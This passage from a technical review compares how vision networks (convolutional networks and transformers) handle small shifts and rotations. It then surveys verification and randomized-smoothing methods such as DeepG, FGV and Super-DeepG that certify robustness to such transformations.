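| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Plain ViT | – | – | 71.0% | 37.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |

DINOv2 appears almost invariant to shifts when the test is whether a random shift changes its predicted label, but quite fragile when the test is whether the worst-case shift changes the image's nearest neighbour.

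The ranking also depends on the measure. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the label stayed the same slightly less often with OpenCLIP than with ResNet-50, but the nearest neighbour stayed the same 11 percentage points more often. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the label stayed the same for 65.3 per cent of pictures with OpenCLIP and 69.8 per cent with ResNet-50, while the nearest neighbour stayed the same for 22.2 per cent with OpenCLIP and 10.4 per cent with ResNet-50. A developer might therefore prefer ResNet-50 for classification and OpenCLIP for image search.

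Accuracy explains part of this difference. Shifman and Weiss note that more accurate models tend to keep their labels more often. Of the models in the table, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L, both about 84 per cent accurate, changed their labels least often. OpenCLIP, which was 69 per cent accurate, changed its labels most often, although its accuracy was measured with a nearest-neighbour classifier and the other two models' accuracy with a trained linear layer.

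ConvNeXt-L did better than DINOv2 on all four measures at every shift size tested. Their label scores differ by only about a point, which could be chance with 1,000 pictures. Their worst-case neighbour scores differ by 2 to 5 points, which is somewhat stronger evidence. The plain ViT had the least stable neighbours, well behind ResNet-50. Both were trained on ImageNet labels, so this is the table's closest comparison of architectures on the same data, and it favours the convolutional network.

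DINOv2's patches may cause some of the changes in its predictions. Shifman and Weiss moved the crop sideways over a picture of a black widow spider and found that the probability of the correct class rose and fell repeatedly. They attribute this to the patches, which don't overlap. The patches are 14 pixels wide, so an effect of the patch grid should repeat about every 14 pixels. Testing for that spacing over many pictures would give better evidence than a few examples.

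### Architecture, data and training

Gunasekar argued in 2022 that data and augmentation can make up for differences in architecture. Without augmentation, networks that didn't use convolutions were less accurate and lost more accuracy under shifts. Training on random crops that moved the image by up to 4 pixels made every architecture more robust, even to larger shifts than it had seen in training. In some cases, crops that moved the image by only 1 or 2 pixels were enough.

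Transformers and other non-convolutional networks remained less accurate than convolutional networks when trained with these crops alone. Adding random image distortions, erased rectangles and blends of two pictures to the training largely closed the gap, both on ordinary pictures and under large shifts. Shifman and Weiss quote Gunasekar's suggestion that with enough data, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors".

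OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on enormous datasets, yet their predictions still changed after one-pixel shifts, which is good evidence that data on that scale doesn't guarantee invariance. This doesn't refute Gunasekar's results on augmentation, which concern accuracy under large shifts rather than changes in individual labels.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated architecture from training by comparing ResNet-18 and a vision transformer before and after they trained on ImageNet. If d is the distance between a picture's features and those of its transformed copy, and b is the distance between the features of two random pictures, their invariance score is

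(b − d) / b

A score of 1 means that the features didn't change. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the score is 0.8.

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts, even without augmentation, and standard augmentation added only a little more. The transformer scored slightly higher on invariance than ResNet-18 after training and, surprisingly, also scored higher before training. The untrained ResNet-18 wasn't invariant, but its features changed predictably with the shift, as equivariance requires. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the training data contribute more to invariance than architecture or augmentation does.

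A transformer can do well on the invariance score and still do badly in the crop-shift test, as the plain ViT did. The invariance score compares the change in features with the distance between two random pictures, which is usually large. The nearest-neighbour crop-shift test compares pictures from the same class, where a much smaller change can produce a different match.

Convolutional networks also benefit from training on shifted images. A ResNet-18 that Bouchacourt and colleagues trained without augmentation reached 63.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Random shifts of up to 30 per cent of the image's width and height raised this to 69.1 per cent, close to the 70.1 per cent from standard cropping and resizing. The gain should have been much smaller if the architecture had already made the network fully invariant to shifts.

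Michaeli and Soudry trained the same small transformer, XCiT-Nano, with and without pretraining on ImageNet, which allows a more direct test of pretraining. The benefit of the extra data depended on the task. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, pretraining raised consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts from 91.6 to 95.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10 consistency stayed at 98.0 per cent, and on CIFAR-100 it fell slightly, from 90.3 to 89.4 per cent.

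Model size also affects robustness. XCiT-Small kept a larger share of its correct ImageNet classifications than XCiT-Nano under the worst whole-pixel shift, and ConvNeXt-L was more stable than ConvNeXt-T on every measure. Comparing a small convolutional network with a large transformer could therefore confuse the effect of size with that of architecture.

*Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) tried to account for differences in accuracy between models by plotting accuracy on shifted pictures of dogs against accuracy on centred ones, with a trend line through four convolutional networks. The transformers lay near or above the line, so they lost no more accuracy than a convolutional network that did equally well on centred pictures would. However, four networks are few for a trend line. The plot also used a shift of 16 pixels, which would have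 been unusually easy for the transformers if they had 16-pixel patches, because it would have kept the patches intact.

### Shift-equivariant transformers

Polyphase sampling, which gives convolutional networks exact invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, also works for transformers. With 16×16-pixel patches, there are 256 ways to place the patch grid on an image, and a polyphase transformer selects one based on the image's content. Later layers must use relative position codes, or no position codes, to preserve the invariance.

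Shifman and Weiss list published results for polyphase versions of two transformers that shrink their feature maps in stages. Polyphase SwinV2 had 79.9 per cent accuracy and 99.98 per cent consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and polyphase MViTv2 had 77.5 and 100 per cent. Like their convolutional counterparts, these networks are not guaranteed to be consistent under shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

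In October 2025, Michaeli and Soudry introduced an alias-free transformer to handle those shifts. They started from XCiT, which creates its tokens with several small convolutions instead of one large step. Reducing the resolution by a factor of 16 at once would require a blur that removed most of the fine detail. With several smaller reductions, the early layers can use that detail before a filter removes it. They also adopted the finer grid for nonlinear functions and the layer-wide normalisation from AFC, the alias-free convolutional network, and they left out position codes.

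Attention is the remaining obstacle. The tokens form a table X with one row per patch and one column per feature. Each column records one feature across the image, so it moves when the image moves. The columns of Q, K and V are linear combinations of these columns with fixed weights, so they move in the same way.

Ordinary attention uses QKᵀ, which compares patches. A shift-equivariant version can use KᵀV, which compares features. Each entry of KᵀV multiplies a column of K by a column of V, position by position, and adds up the products:

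(KᵀV)ᵢⱼ = Σₙ K(n, i) V(n, j)

Suppose the two columns are 1 2 0 1 and 3 1 2 0. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5. If both columns shift cyclically by one place, they become 1 1 2 0 and 0 3 1 2, and the sum is again 0 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 5.

The sum also stays the same under a fractional shift if the columns contain no detail too fine for the grid. Shifting a column changes the phase of each of its waves, meaning where the wave's peaks lie. Both columns move by the same distance, so waves of the same frequency change phase by the same amount, and the two changes cancel in the product. KᵀV is therefore invariant, and so is any function f of it. The output of the attention layer is

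Q f(KᵀV)

Each column of this output is a weighted sum of the columns of Q, and the weights don't change under the shift, so the output moves with the picture. The same argument applies to XCiT's own attention, which multiplies V by a softmax of KᵀQ. The softmax doesn't change when the picture moves because its input doesn't change.

The table compares three versions of XCiT-Small. The whole-pixel search covered cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, and the half-pixel search covered up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

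| Version | Clean accuracy | Half-pixel consistency | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Polyphase | 81.3% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free version lost less than a point of accuracy under the worst half-pixel shift, while the standard version lost almost 11 points. The half-pixel search is easier for the polyphase version than it looks, because that version makes the same prediction for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, which reduces the 169 shifts to four distinct cases. Shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel would probably lower its accuracy further.

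The alias-free version isn't perfectly invariant because it keeps GELU, which creates some detail that even the finer grid can't represent. Replacing GELU with polynomials in XCiT-Nano raised half-pixel consistency from 98.4 to 99.6 per cent but lowered accuracy from 70.4 to 65.8 per cent. Polynomials lowered accuracy much less in the alias-free convolutional network. Michaeli and Soudry traced most of the transformer's accuracy loss to the few convolutions that create the tokens.

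The alias-free XCiT-Small also had higher worst-case accuracy under more natural shifts (crop shifts and bilinear sub-pixel shifts) than the standard and polyphase versions, Swin, CvT and a plain ViT with more than three times as many weights. However, it took 487 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the standard version and 98 for the polyphase one. It was also less accurate than the standard version when both were trained from scratch on small datasets, with 83.4 per cent against 85.3 on CIFAR-100.

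### Small rotations

A 5° rotation changes what each patch contains and where the patch edges cut through the picture. None of the shift-equivariant designs addresses this.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) directly compared ResNets and vision transformers, using the kind of grid search that Engstrom and colleagues introduced. The search combined rotations with shifts large enough to span a 32-pixel patch. Both types of model were vulnerable. Transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy, so patch size mattered more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network.

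Later searches also found large differences within each family. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a plain ViT did worse than ResNet-50. A large BEiT, also a transformer, did better than both, and ResNet-34 did far worse. In the affine attack by Echim and colleagues, both transformers lost less accuracy than both convolutional networks, though that search was weak.

Training on upright photographs may make networks less tolerant of rotation. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training on ImageNet made features more invariant to shifts but less invariant to rotation. They argue that networks become more invariant to variations that are common in their training data and less invariant to others.

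Some researchers have instead designed the transformer itself to handle rotation. In *Equi-ViT*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the step that creates the tokens with filters made of concentric rings. The weights depend only on the distance from the centre, so a filter looks nearly the same at every angle. They trained classifiers on microscope images of bowel tissue without rotated copies, then tested them on images rotated in 10° steps. Tissue has no natural upright position, so the correct label doesn't depend on the angle.

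| Classifier | Original images | Average over rotations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-18, ring filters | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Convolutional network, rotated filter copies | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| ViT | 88.2% | 83.1% |
| ViT, ring filters | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| ViT, rotated filter copies | 85.5% | 74.5% |

The ordinary ResNet and ViT were similarly robust, losing 6.4 and 5.1 points. Ring filters nearly eliminated the loss in both. Rotated filter copies helped the convolutional network but not the transformer. Chen and colleagues suggest that this design works poorly at angles that fall between the ones it was built for, which include quarter turns. That can't be the whole explanation, because a convolutional network using the same method lost only 1.3 points. The transformer may have failed to use the rotated features consistently in its later layers.

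Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, made every part of the transformer equivariant to quarter turns. Their network creates tokens with rotated copies of each filter and shares the attention weights among the copies. Places in the patch grid that a quarter turn exchanges, such as the four corners, have the same position code. These changes raised a small Swin's ImageNet accuracy from 81.0 to 82.1 per cent and a tiny ViT's from 74.3 to 74.4. The proof covers only quarter turns and, in a corresponding version, reflections, so it gives no guarantee for a 5° rotation.

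Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) tested smaller angles in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*. They trained two versions of a small transformer on upright pictures. The versions differed only in their position codes, which were either learned in the ordinary way or calculated from the similarities between patches. The pictures included arrows, which the model had to classify by direction, and small pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST.

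| Pictures | Rotation | Learned codes | Similarity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 5° | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Arrows | 10° | 74.5% | 97.0% |
| Arrows | 25° | 33.5% | 82.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 5° | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 15° | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 30° | 32.8% | 23.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 15° | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| Geometric shapes | 45° | 69.8% | 63.5% |

Position codes affected how well this transformer handled small rotations. The similarity codes did better at small angles on every dataset, but worse at larger angles on two of them. The results start at 5°, so some of the 8-point difference on FashionMNIST may already have been present on upright images. The experiment used fixed angles and had no convolutional network for comparison.

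Santomauro and colleagues also prove that the similarity codes change by at most a constant times the change in the tokens. In the proof, the rotation acts on each token's list of features. Rotating a picture mixes pixels from neighbouring patches and moves content across the grid, which is not a rotation of those lists. The bound therefore doesn't limit how much rotating the picture by a given angle can change the codes.

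## Proofs that cover every angle and shift in a range

A grid search over angles, however fine, can't rule out errors between its points without a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 at both 4° and 6°. If the lead can't change by more than 1.5 per degree, it stays at 0.5 or above everywhere in between, so the label stays correct. If the limit is 3 per degree, the lead could fall to −1 at 5°, so the two tests don't rule out an error there.

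A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. For a large network, the provable limits are usually far too high to be useful. Proof methods therefore either test every possible picture or apply the limit to individual pixels, whose values follow a known formula.

### Testing every possible picture

There are only 49 ways to shift a picture by whole pixels, up to 3 in each direction, so testing all 49 proves whether any of them causes the classifier to mislabel that picture. Michaeli and Soudry tested all 169 whole-pixel shifts in their range, so their worst-case accuracies are also exact.

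*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) extended this idea to rotation with a program called VeriVis. It relies on the fact that if software fills each output pixel by copying the nearest original pixel, many slightly different angles produce exactly the same picture. For example, a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre copies the same original pixel until the angle reaches about 0.29°, then a neighbouring one until 0.86°, and then the next until 1.43°. One test therefore covers every angle between two successive changes anywhere in the picture. For a 299 × 299 picture and rotations of up to 2° in either direction, VeriVis needs at most 95,496 tests.

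VeriVis uses only a system's outputs, so it also works on commercial services whose networks are secret. Pei and colleagues tested 15 vision systems with twelve kinds of transformation, including blurring and changes in brightness, and verified about 32 per cent of images on average. For classifiers, the top answer for the transformed image had to be among the top k answers for the original. An image could therefore be verified even if the classifier had mislabelled the original.

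This approach does not work with bilinear interpolation, because pixel values then change continuously with the angle. Even a narrow range therefore contains infinitely many pictures, as Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*.

### How DeepG bounds one pixel

Their verifier, DeepG, encloses this infinite set in a slightly larger one that is easier to describe. For each pixel, it finds two straight lines that depend on the angle, one that never rises above the pixel's true value and one that never falls below it. A separate program then checks the network on every picture whose pixels all lie between their lines. These pictures include every rotated picture in the range, so a successful check is a proof, but they also include some that no rotation can produce, so a failed check may be a false alarm.

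DeepG starts by sampling. Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of an MNIST digit through rotations of 0 to π/4 radians (45°):

| Angle φ, in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Trial lower line, 1.07 − 0.9φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

DeepG considers only lines that stay at or below the five samples and picks the one closest to them on average. But this line may be too high at other angles. At an angle of zero it gives 1.07, although no pixel value can exceed 1.

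DeepG therefore has to find out how far the line can rise above the pixel's true value. Call the line minus the value the excess. If the excess can't change faster than L per radian, then anywhere in an interval

excess ≤ excess at the centre + L × half the interval's width

DeepG calculates L from the formulas for rotation and interpolation, so L holds at every angle, not just the sampled ones. In the table below, L is 1.2. This number and the pixel values at 0.05 and 0.15 are invented for illustration, and the other pixel values are from the paper.

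| Interval | Centre | Line | Pixel value | Excess at centre | Highest possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.710 | 0.920 | −0.21 | −0.21 + 1.2 × 0.1 = −0.09 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0 | 0 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.025 | 0.985 | 0.04 | 0.04 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.935 | 0.975 | −0.04 | −0.04 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

Between 0.3 and 0.5 radians, the highest possible excess is negative, so the line is not too high there. Between 0 and 0.2 radians, it could be too high by up to 0.12, and cutting this interval in half lowers the limit to 0.10. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest limit until that limit is within a chosen tolerance of the largest excess it has found. In the paper's calculation, the search returned 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG lowers the line by the sum of these two numbers, to 0.97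 − 0.9φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle from 0 to 45°. It finds the upper line in the same way.

### From pixel bounds to a label

A simpler method would give each pixel a fixed interval from its lowest to its highest value, but this discards information about how pixels change together. Suppose two pixels rise in step from 0.4 to 0.6 as the picture turns, and a filter subtracts one from the other. The result is zero at every angle, and two lines that depend on the same angle can show this. With only an interval for each pixel, a verifier has to allow for any difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors build up as the verifier works through the layers.

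The verifier calculates each layer's bounds from the previous layer's bounds. It certifies the picture if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. Bounds over a wide range of angles are loose, so DeepG splits the range into slices, and this check must succeed on every slice.

The next table gives the share of pictures certified, out of those that the network classified correctly before any movement.

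| Dataset and range | Fixed intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |

Later papers count misclassified pictures as failures, which lowers the two 87.8 per cent figures to 86 per cent for MNIST and 65 per cent for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 65 of the 74 correctly classified pictures. Random rotations fooled the network on eight of the other nine, leaving one picture undecided.

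The share of pictures that DeepG could certify also depended heavily on how the network was trained. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, it certified 12 per cent of pictures after standard training, 20 per cent after training against L∞ attacks, 47 per cent after training on random shifts and 77 per cent after training on both. L∞ training alone barely improved actual robustness, since random shifts fooled the standard network on 52 per cent of pictures and the L∞-trained one on 46 per cent. Balunović and colleagues explain that the gap between the two lines bounding a pixel's value acts like noise in that value. L∞ training makes a network tolerate such noise, which makes the proof easier.

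The checks become slow on larger networks. For rotations of up to 2° on a small residual network, DeepG certified 91 per cent of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, but the network verifier took an average of 528 seconds per picture. Finding the lines took about 25 seconds.

### Interval bounds with matching training

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) went back to fixed intervals because computers can calculate them very quickly, but these intervals can be loose. In one example, a 3 × 3 picture grows or shrinks by up to 2 per cent, and the method places the value of one corner pixel between 0.53 and 0.57. The true value cannot exceed 0.55, because it is a weighted average of the pixel's original value, 0.55, and the values of three darker neighbours. The interval is too wide because the calculation lets all four weights take their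 highest values at once.

Very thin slices reduce this error. The verifier, called FGV, is also fast enough to use during training, so a network can learn to be easy to certify. The training objective is

κ × (loss on a randomly moved picture) + (1 − κ) × (loss for the worst scores that the bounds allow)

At each training step, the bounds cover only a small part of the range, around the random movement. This part changes from step to step, so training covers the whole range over time. During training, κ falls from 1 to 0.5.

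With this training, FGV certified 94.2 per cent of the 10,000 MNIST test pictures for rotations of up to 30°, in less than a thousandth of a second each. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, it certified 63.2 per cent, and the network's clean accuracy was 80.5 per cent. The CIFAR-10 certification required 100,000 slices for each picture, each 0.0002° wide.

The main drawback is that FGV needs a specially trained network. When Cohen and colleagues ran it on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, which had no such training, the certified share stopped rising at 23 per cent however thin they made the slices. DeepG can certify 65 per cent. Even specially trained networks were inaccurate on harder pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, the larger of two networks had a clean accuracy of 32.2 per cent, and FGV certified 17.4 per cent of pictures for rotations of up to 5°.

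The results were better for a network that steers a car from camera pictures. For rotations of up to 2°, FGV narrowed the possible steering angles for a picture to a range of 5.4° on average. The best ordinary network was slightly more accurate (its average error was 4.9° compared with 5.4°), but FGV could only narrow its steering angles to an average range of 178°, out of a possible 180°.

### Piecewise linear bounds

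Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, made the bounds tighter instead of faster. They place several lines below each pixel's value and several above it, and at each angle they use the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper ones. In their tests they used two of each:

max(w₁φ + b₁, w₂φ + b₂) ≤ pixel value ≤ min(w₃φ + b₃, w₄φ + b₄)

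A second lower line helps most when a pixel's value has one sharp bend. If a thin dark stroke passes over a bright pixel, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and rises again, forming a V. A single lower line has to pass at or below 0.1 in the middle, so it is far below the true value on at least one side. Two lines can follow both sides of the V.

These bounds need a network verifier that can handle them. Batten and colleagues used a complete verifier, which, given enough time, gives a definite answer for the set of pictures it receives. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, using two lines instead of one raised the share of pictures certified for rotations of up to 10° from 20 to 48 per cent. Each picture took about 17 minutes on average, with a limit of 30 minutes.

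Using two lines instead of one helps less when the range is already cut into slices, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 2° and sheared by up to 2 per cent, DeepG certified 54 per cent of the correctly classified images. The complete verifier raised this to 65 per cent with single lines and 66 per cent with two, so nearly all the gain came from the verifier.

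### Super-DeepG

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's single lines but calculates them in a way suited to graphics processors. The best trial line always touches at least one sample, because otherwise it could be moved closer to the samples. Super-DeepG therefore uses a formula to find the best line through each sample, then keeps the best of these. It does this for all the pixels at once.

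It also replaces the repeated splitting with a single pass. It cuts each slice of the range into N equal parts and checks the centres of all of them together. To keep the error below a tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ L × width of the slice / (2ε)

On MNIST, L was about 29 per radian, or 0.5 per degree. A slice 1° wide must therefore be divided into about 250 parts for a tolerance of 0.001.

The next table covers 100 test pictures from each dataset and counts misclassified pictures as failures.

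| Dataset and rotation | Clean accuracy | Slice width | Certified, DeepG | Time | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | 98% | 6° | 86% | 48 s | 86% | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, up to 30° | 98% | 1° | 98% | 211 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 74% | 1° | 65% | 2,390 s | 65% | 7.6 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, up to 5° | 59% | 0.02° | – | – | 18% | 3.7 s |

On MNIST, thinner slices were enough to certify every digit that the network had classified correctly. Batten and colleagues had certified 91 of the same 100 digits with wider slices, taking 28 seconds per digit. DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, so the speedup of up to 526 times comes partly from the hardware. Using fewer samples cut the CIFAR-10 time to 1.9 seconds without changing the result.

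The Tiny ImageNet network was not trained for geometric robustness. Its certified share is about the same as that of the specially trained network of Yang, Laurel and colleagues, but its clean accuracy is nearly twice as high. Of the 59 correctly classified pictures, 41 remained undecided. Some may have a damaging rotation, and for others the bounds may be too loose. With only 100 pictures, the sampling error on the 18 per cent certified share is about 8 points either way.

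Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, aim to verify networks that detect the runway as an aircraft lands. Super-DeepG so far handles only classifiers, but they plan to extend it to detectors, which also have to locate the runway in the picture.

### What a certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one picture and one trained network, for one range of movements, one interpolation rule and one way of filling the border. Pei and colleagues call this local safety, whereas global safety would cover every possible input. Certifying 98 of 100 test digits supports a statistical estimate that most similar digits are safe too, but it doesn't prove that any particular untested digit is safe.

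The interpolation rule matters because the certificate covers images computed by averaging pixels from an existing photograph. A camera that turns by 5° takes a new photograph, which may differ slightly from every image in the certified set. Sensor noise or a small pixel attack can also move an image outside that set.

Certifying a classifier against rotation and translation separately doesn't certify it against both together. In the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues, many MNIST digits were misclassified only when rotation and translation were combined. The main tests of DeepG, FGV, the piecewise linear method and Super-DeepG don't include this combination, even though the methods allow it. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. If Super-DeepG used 250 parts for each of three parameters, it would have to check 250³, or about 15.6 million, centres per slice.

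Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the piecewise linear method to homographies in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, to model real cameras more closely. A homography is a transformation that includes perspective, and it describes how the picture of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, changes when the camera moves. They varied one kind of camera movement at a time. On MNIST, the certified share was 76 per cent when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, 25 per cent for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°.

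They also tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible. It had no robustness training, and only 16 per cent of test pictures could be certified for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for rotations of 1°. Loose bounds may account for some of the failures, so these figures are lower limits on the classifier's robustness.

How an image's borders are filled after a rotation or shift affects proofs as well as attacks. For rotations of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34 per cent of images when the borders were filled with black and 42 per cent when they were filled by reflecting the image.

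### Proofs and optimisation-based estimates

Some papers call an image verified after a search that doesn't produce guaranteed bounds. GeoRobust, the box-splitting program by Wang and colleagues, estimates the worst case from the steepest changes it has found. If the margin changes more steeply somewhere else, the true minimum can be lower than the estimate. In the opening example, tests might suggest a limit of 1.5 per degree when the true limit is 3, and the search would then miss a failure at 5°.

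*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) introduces a newer method of this kind, called H²V. It runs a single winding curve through the whole range of angles, shifts and other parameters, so that it only has to search along one line. During the search, it refines its estimate of how quickly the result can change along the curve. In theory, the search can stop at a local minimum and wrongly report that a picture is robust. Zhang et al. identify conditions under which the result is a proof, and they found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmark problems.

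H²V can handle ResNet-152 and vision transformers on ImageNet, which are far larger than the networks in the DeepG and Super-DeepG tests. But Cohen and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it doesn't provide the deterministic guarantee they require for aircraft.

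## Statistical guarantees from random transformations

Strict proofs of robustness to rotation work only for fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing gives a weaker, statistical guarantee, but it works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. Like Engstrom and colleagues' voting defence, it classifies many randomly changed copies of a picture and returns the most common label. It also uses the size of the majority to calculate a range of attacks that can't change the result.

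### From a majority to a guaranteed range

Suppose a system shifts each copy of a picture sideways by a random distance, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 4 pixels, and 90 per cent of all such copies would get the label "dog". If an attacker has already moved the picture 3 pixels to the right, the copies' total shifts average 3 pixels instead of zero. The distributions of total shifts with and without the attack overlap heavily, which limits how much the share of copies labelled "dog" can change.

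In the worst case, the network classifies the image as "dog" when the total shift is below some threshold and as something else when it is above. For "dog" to get 90 per cent of the votes, the threshold must be 5.1 pixels, or 1.28 standard deviations, above zero. After the 3-pixel attack, the threshold is only 2.1 pixels above the new average, but "dog" still gets 70 per cent of the votes. Its share falls to half only when the attack reaches 5.1 pixels, so no smaller attack in either direction can change the result.

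Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove the general formula. If the top label has a share of at least p_A and no other label has more than p_B, the answer stays the same for every attack smaller than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the threshold, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. In the example, r is 4/2 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 5.1 pixels. A majority of 60 per cent would guarantee only 1.0 pixel, and one of 99 per cent would guarantee 9.3 pixels.

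The system estimates the shares from a finite number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower limit for p_A. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "dog", the true share is at least about 87.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, which reduces the guaranteed range to 4.6 pixels.

The number of copies also caps the range. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) used 100,000 copies to certify shifts and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the true share is only guaranteed to be at least 99.993 per cent, so the range can't exceed about 3.8σ. The cap is about 76 pixels with σ = 20 pixels and 114 with σ = 30. This explains why *TSS* certified no ImageNet pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels with σ = 20, but 50.0 per cent of them with σ = 30.

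### Why rotations need an extra step

The formula assumes that an attacker's shift followed by a random shift equals one shift by the total distance. Whole-pixel cyclic shifts meet this condition. Li and colleagues say that whole-pixel shifts with reflected borders do too, but ordinary reflection doesn't quite, because it loses the pixels that leave the frame. For example, moving the row 10 20 30 40 50 one place to the right and then back gives 10 20 30 40 30. The guarantee is therefore exact only if the border rule preserves those pixels.

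Rotation fails the condition because of interpolation. Rotating a picture by 15° twice blurs it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation of 30°. Half-pixel shifts cause the same problem on a single row:

| Operation | Row |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Two half-pixel shifts | 0 0 ¼ ½ ¼ |
| One whole-pixel shift | 0 0 0 1 0 |

The L2 distance between the last two rows is about 0.61. If R_β means rotation by β with interpolation, the interpolation error for a picture x is

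ε = R_β(R_γ(x)) − R_{β+γ}(x)

Fischer and colleagues look for an upper limit E on the L2 size of this error. A classifier that tolerates every pixel change up to E gives the twice-rotated and once-rotated pictures the same label, so the formula applies again.

They build such a classifier by smoothing a second time, with random noise on the pixels. The system rotates a picture by many random angles and classifies thousands of noisy versions of each rotated copy. One MNIST digit, with 200 rotations and 10,000 noisy versions of each, required two million classifications and took about 20 seconds. The limit E may fail for a small share ρ of the random angles, so the formula uses p_A − ρ and p_B + ρ instead of p_A and p_B.

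### What Fischer and colleagues could guarantee

Fischer and colleagues tested three versions of their method:

| Version | Treatment of interpolation error | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| BaseSPT | Ignores it | None |
| DistSPT | Estimates a limit from training or test pictures | Certified accuracy that should also hold for similar pictures |
| IndivSPT | Calculates a limit from the received picture | The received picture has the same label as the unseen original |

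DeepG's certificates start from the original picture, but a working system may receive a picture that someone has already rotated. IndivSPT handles this case by calculating the range of values that each original pixel could have had, given the received picture and the allowed angles. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, it gave the correct label for 82 per cent and certified 81 per cent as having the same label as the original. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, the figures were 75 and 59 per cent.

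BaseSPT did well in tests despite having no guarantee. Fischer and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of up to 30° on each picture and kept the one that was worst for the ordinary network. BaseSPT raised accuracy on these rotated pictures from 26 to 85 per cent for CIFAR-10 and from 56 to 76 per cent for ImageNet. An attacker who targeted BaseSPT's vote instead would probably cause more errors.

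DistSPT certified 90 per cent of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30°, but only 22 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures. These are corrected figures, because a software bug affected the results in the conference version of the paper. The ImageNet guarantee is weaker than the other two because it covers only attackers who choose angles at random. Bounding the interpolation error for every possible attack angle took too long, so Fischer and colleagues tried ten random angles instead.

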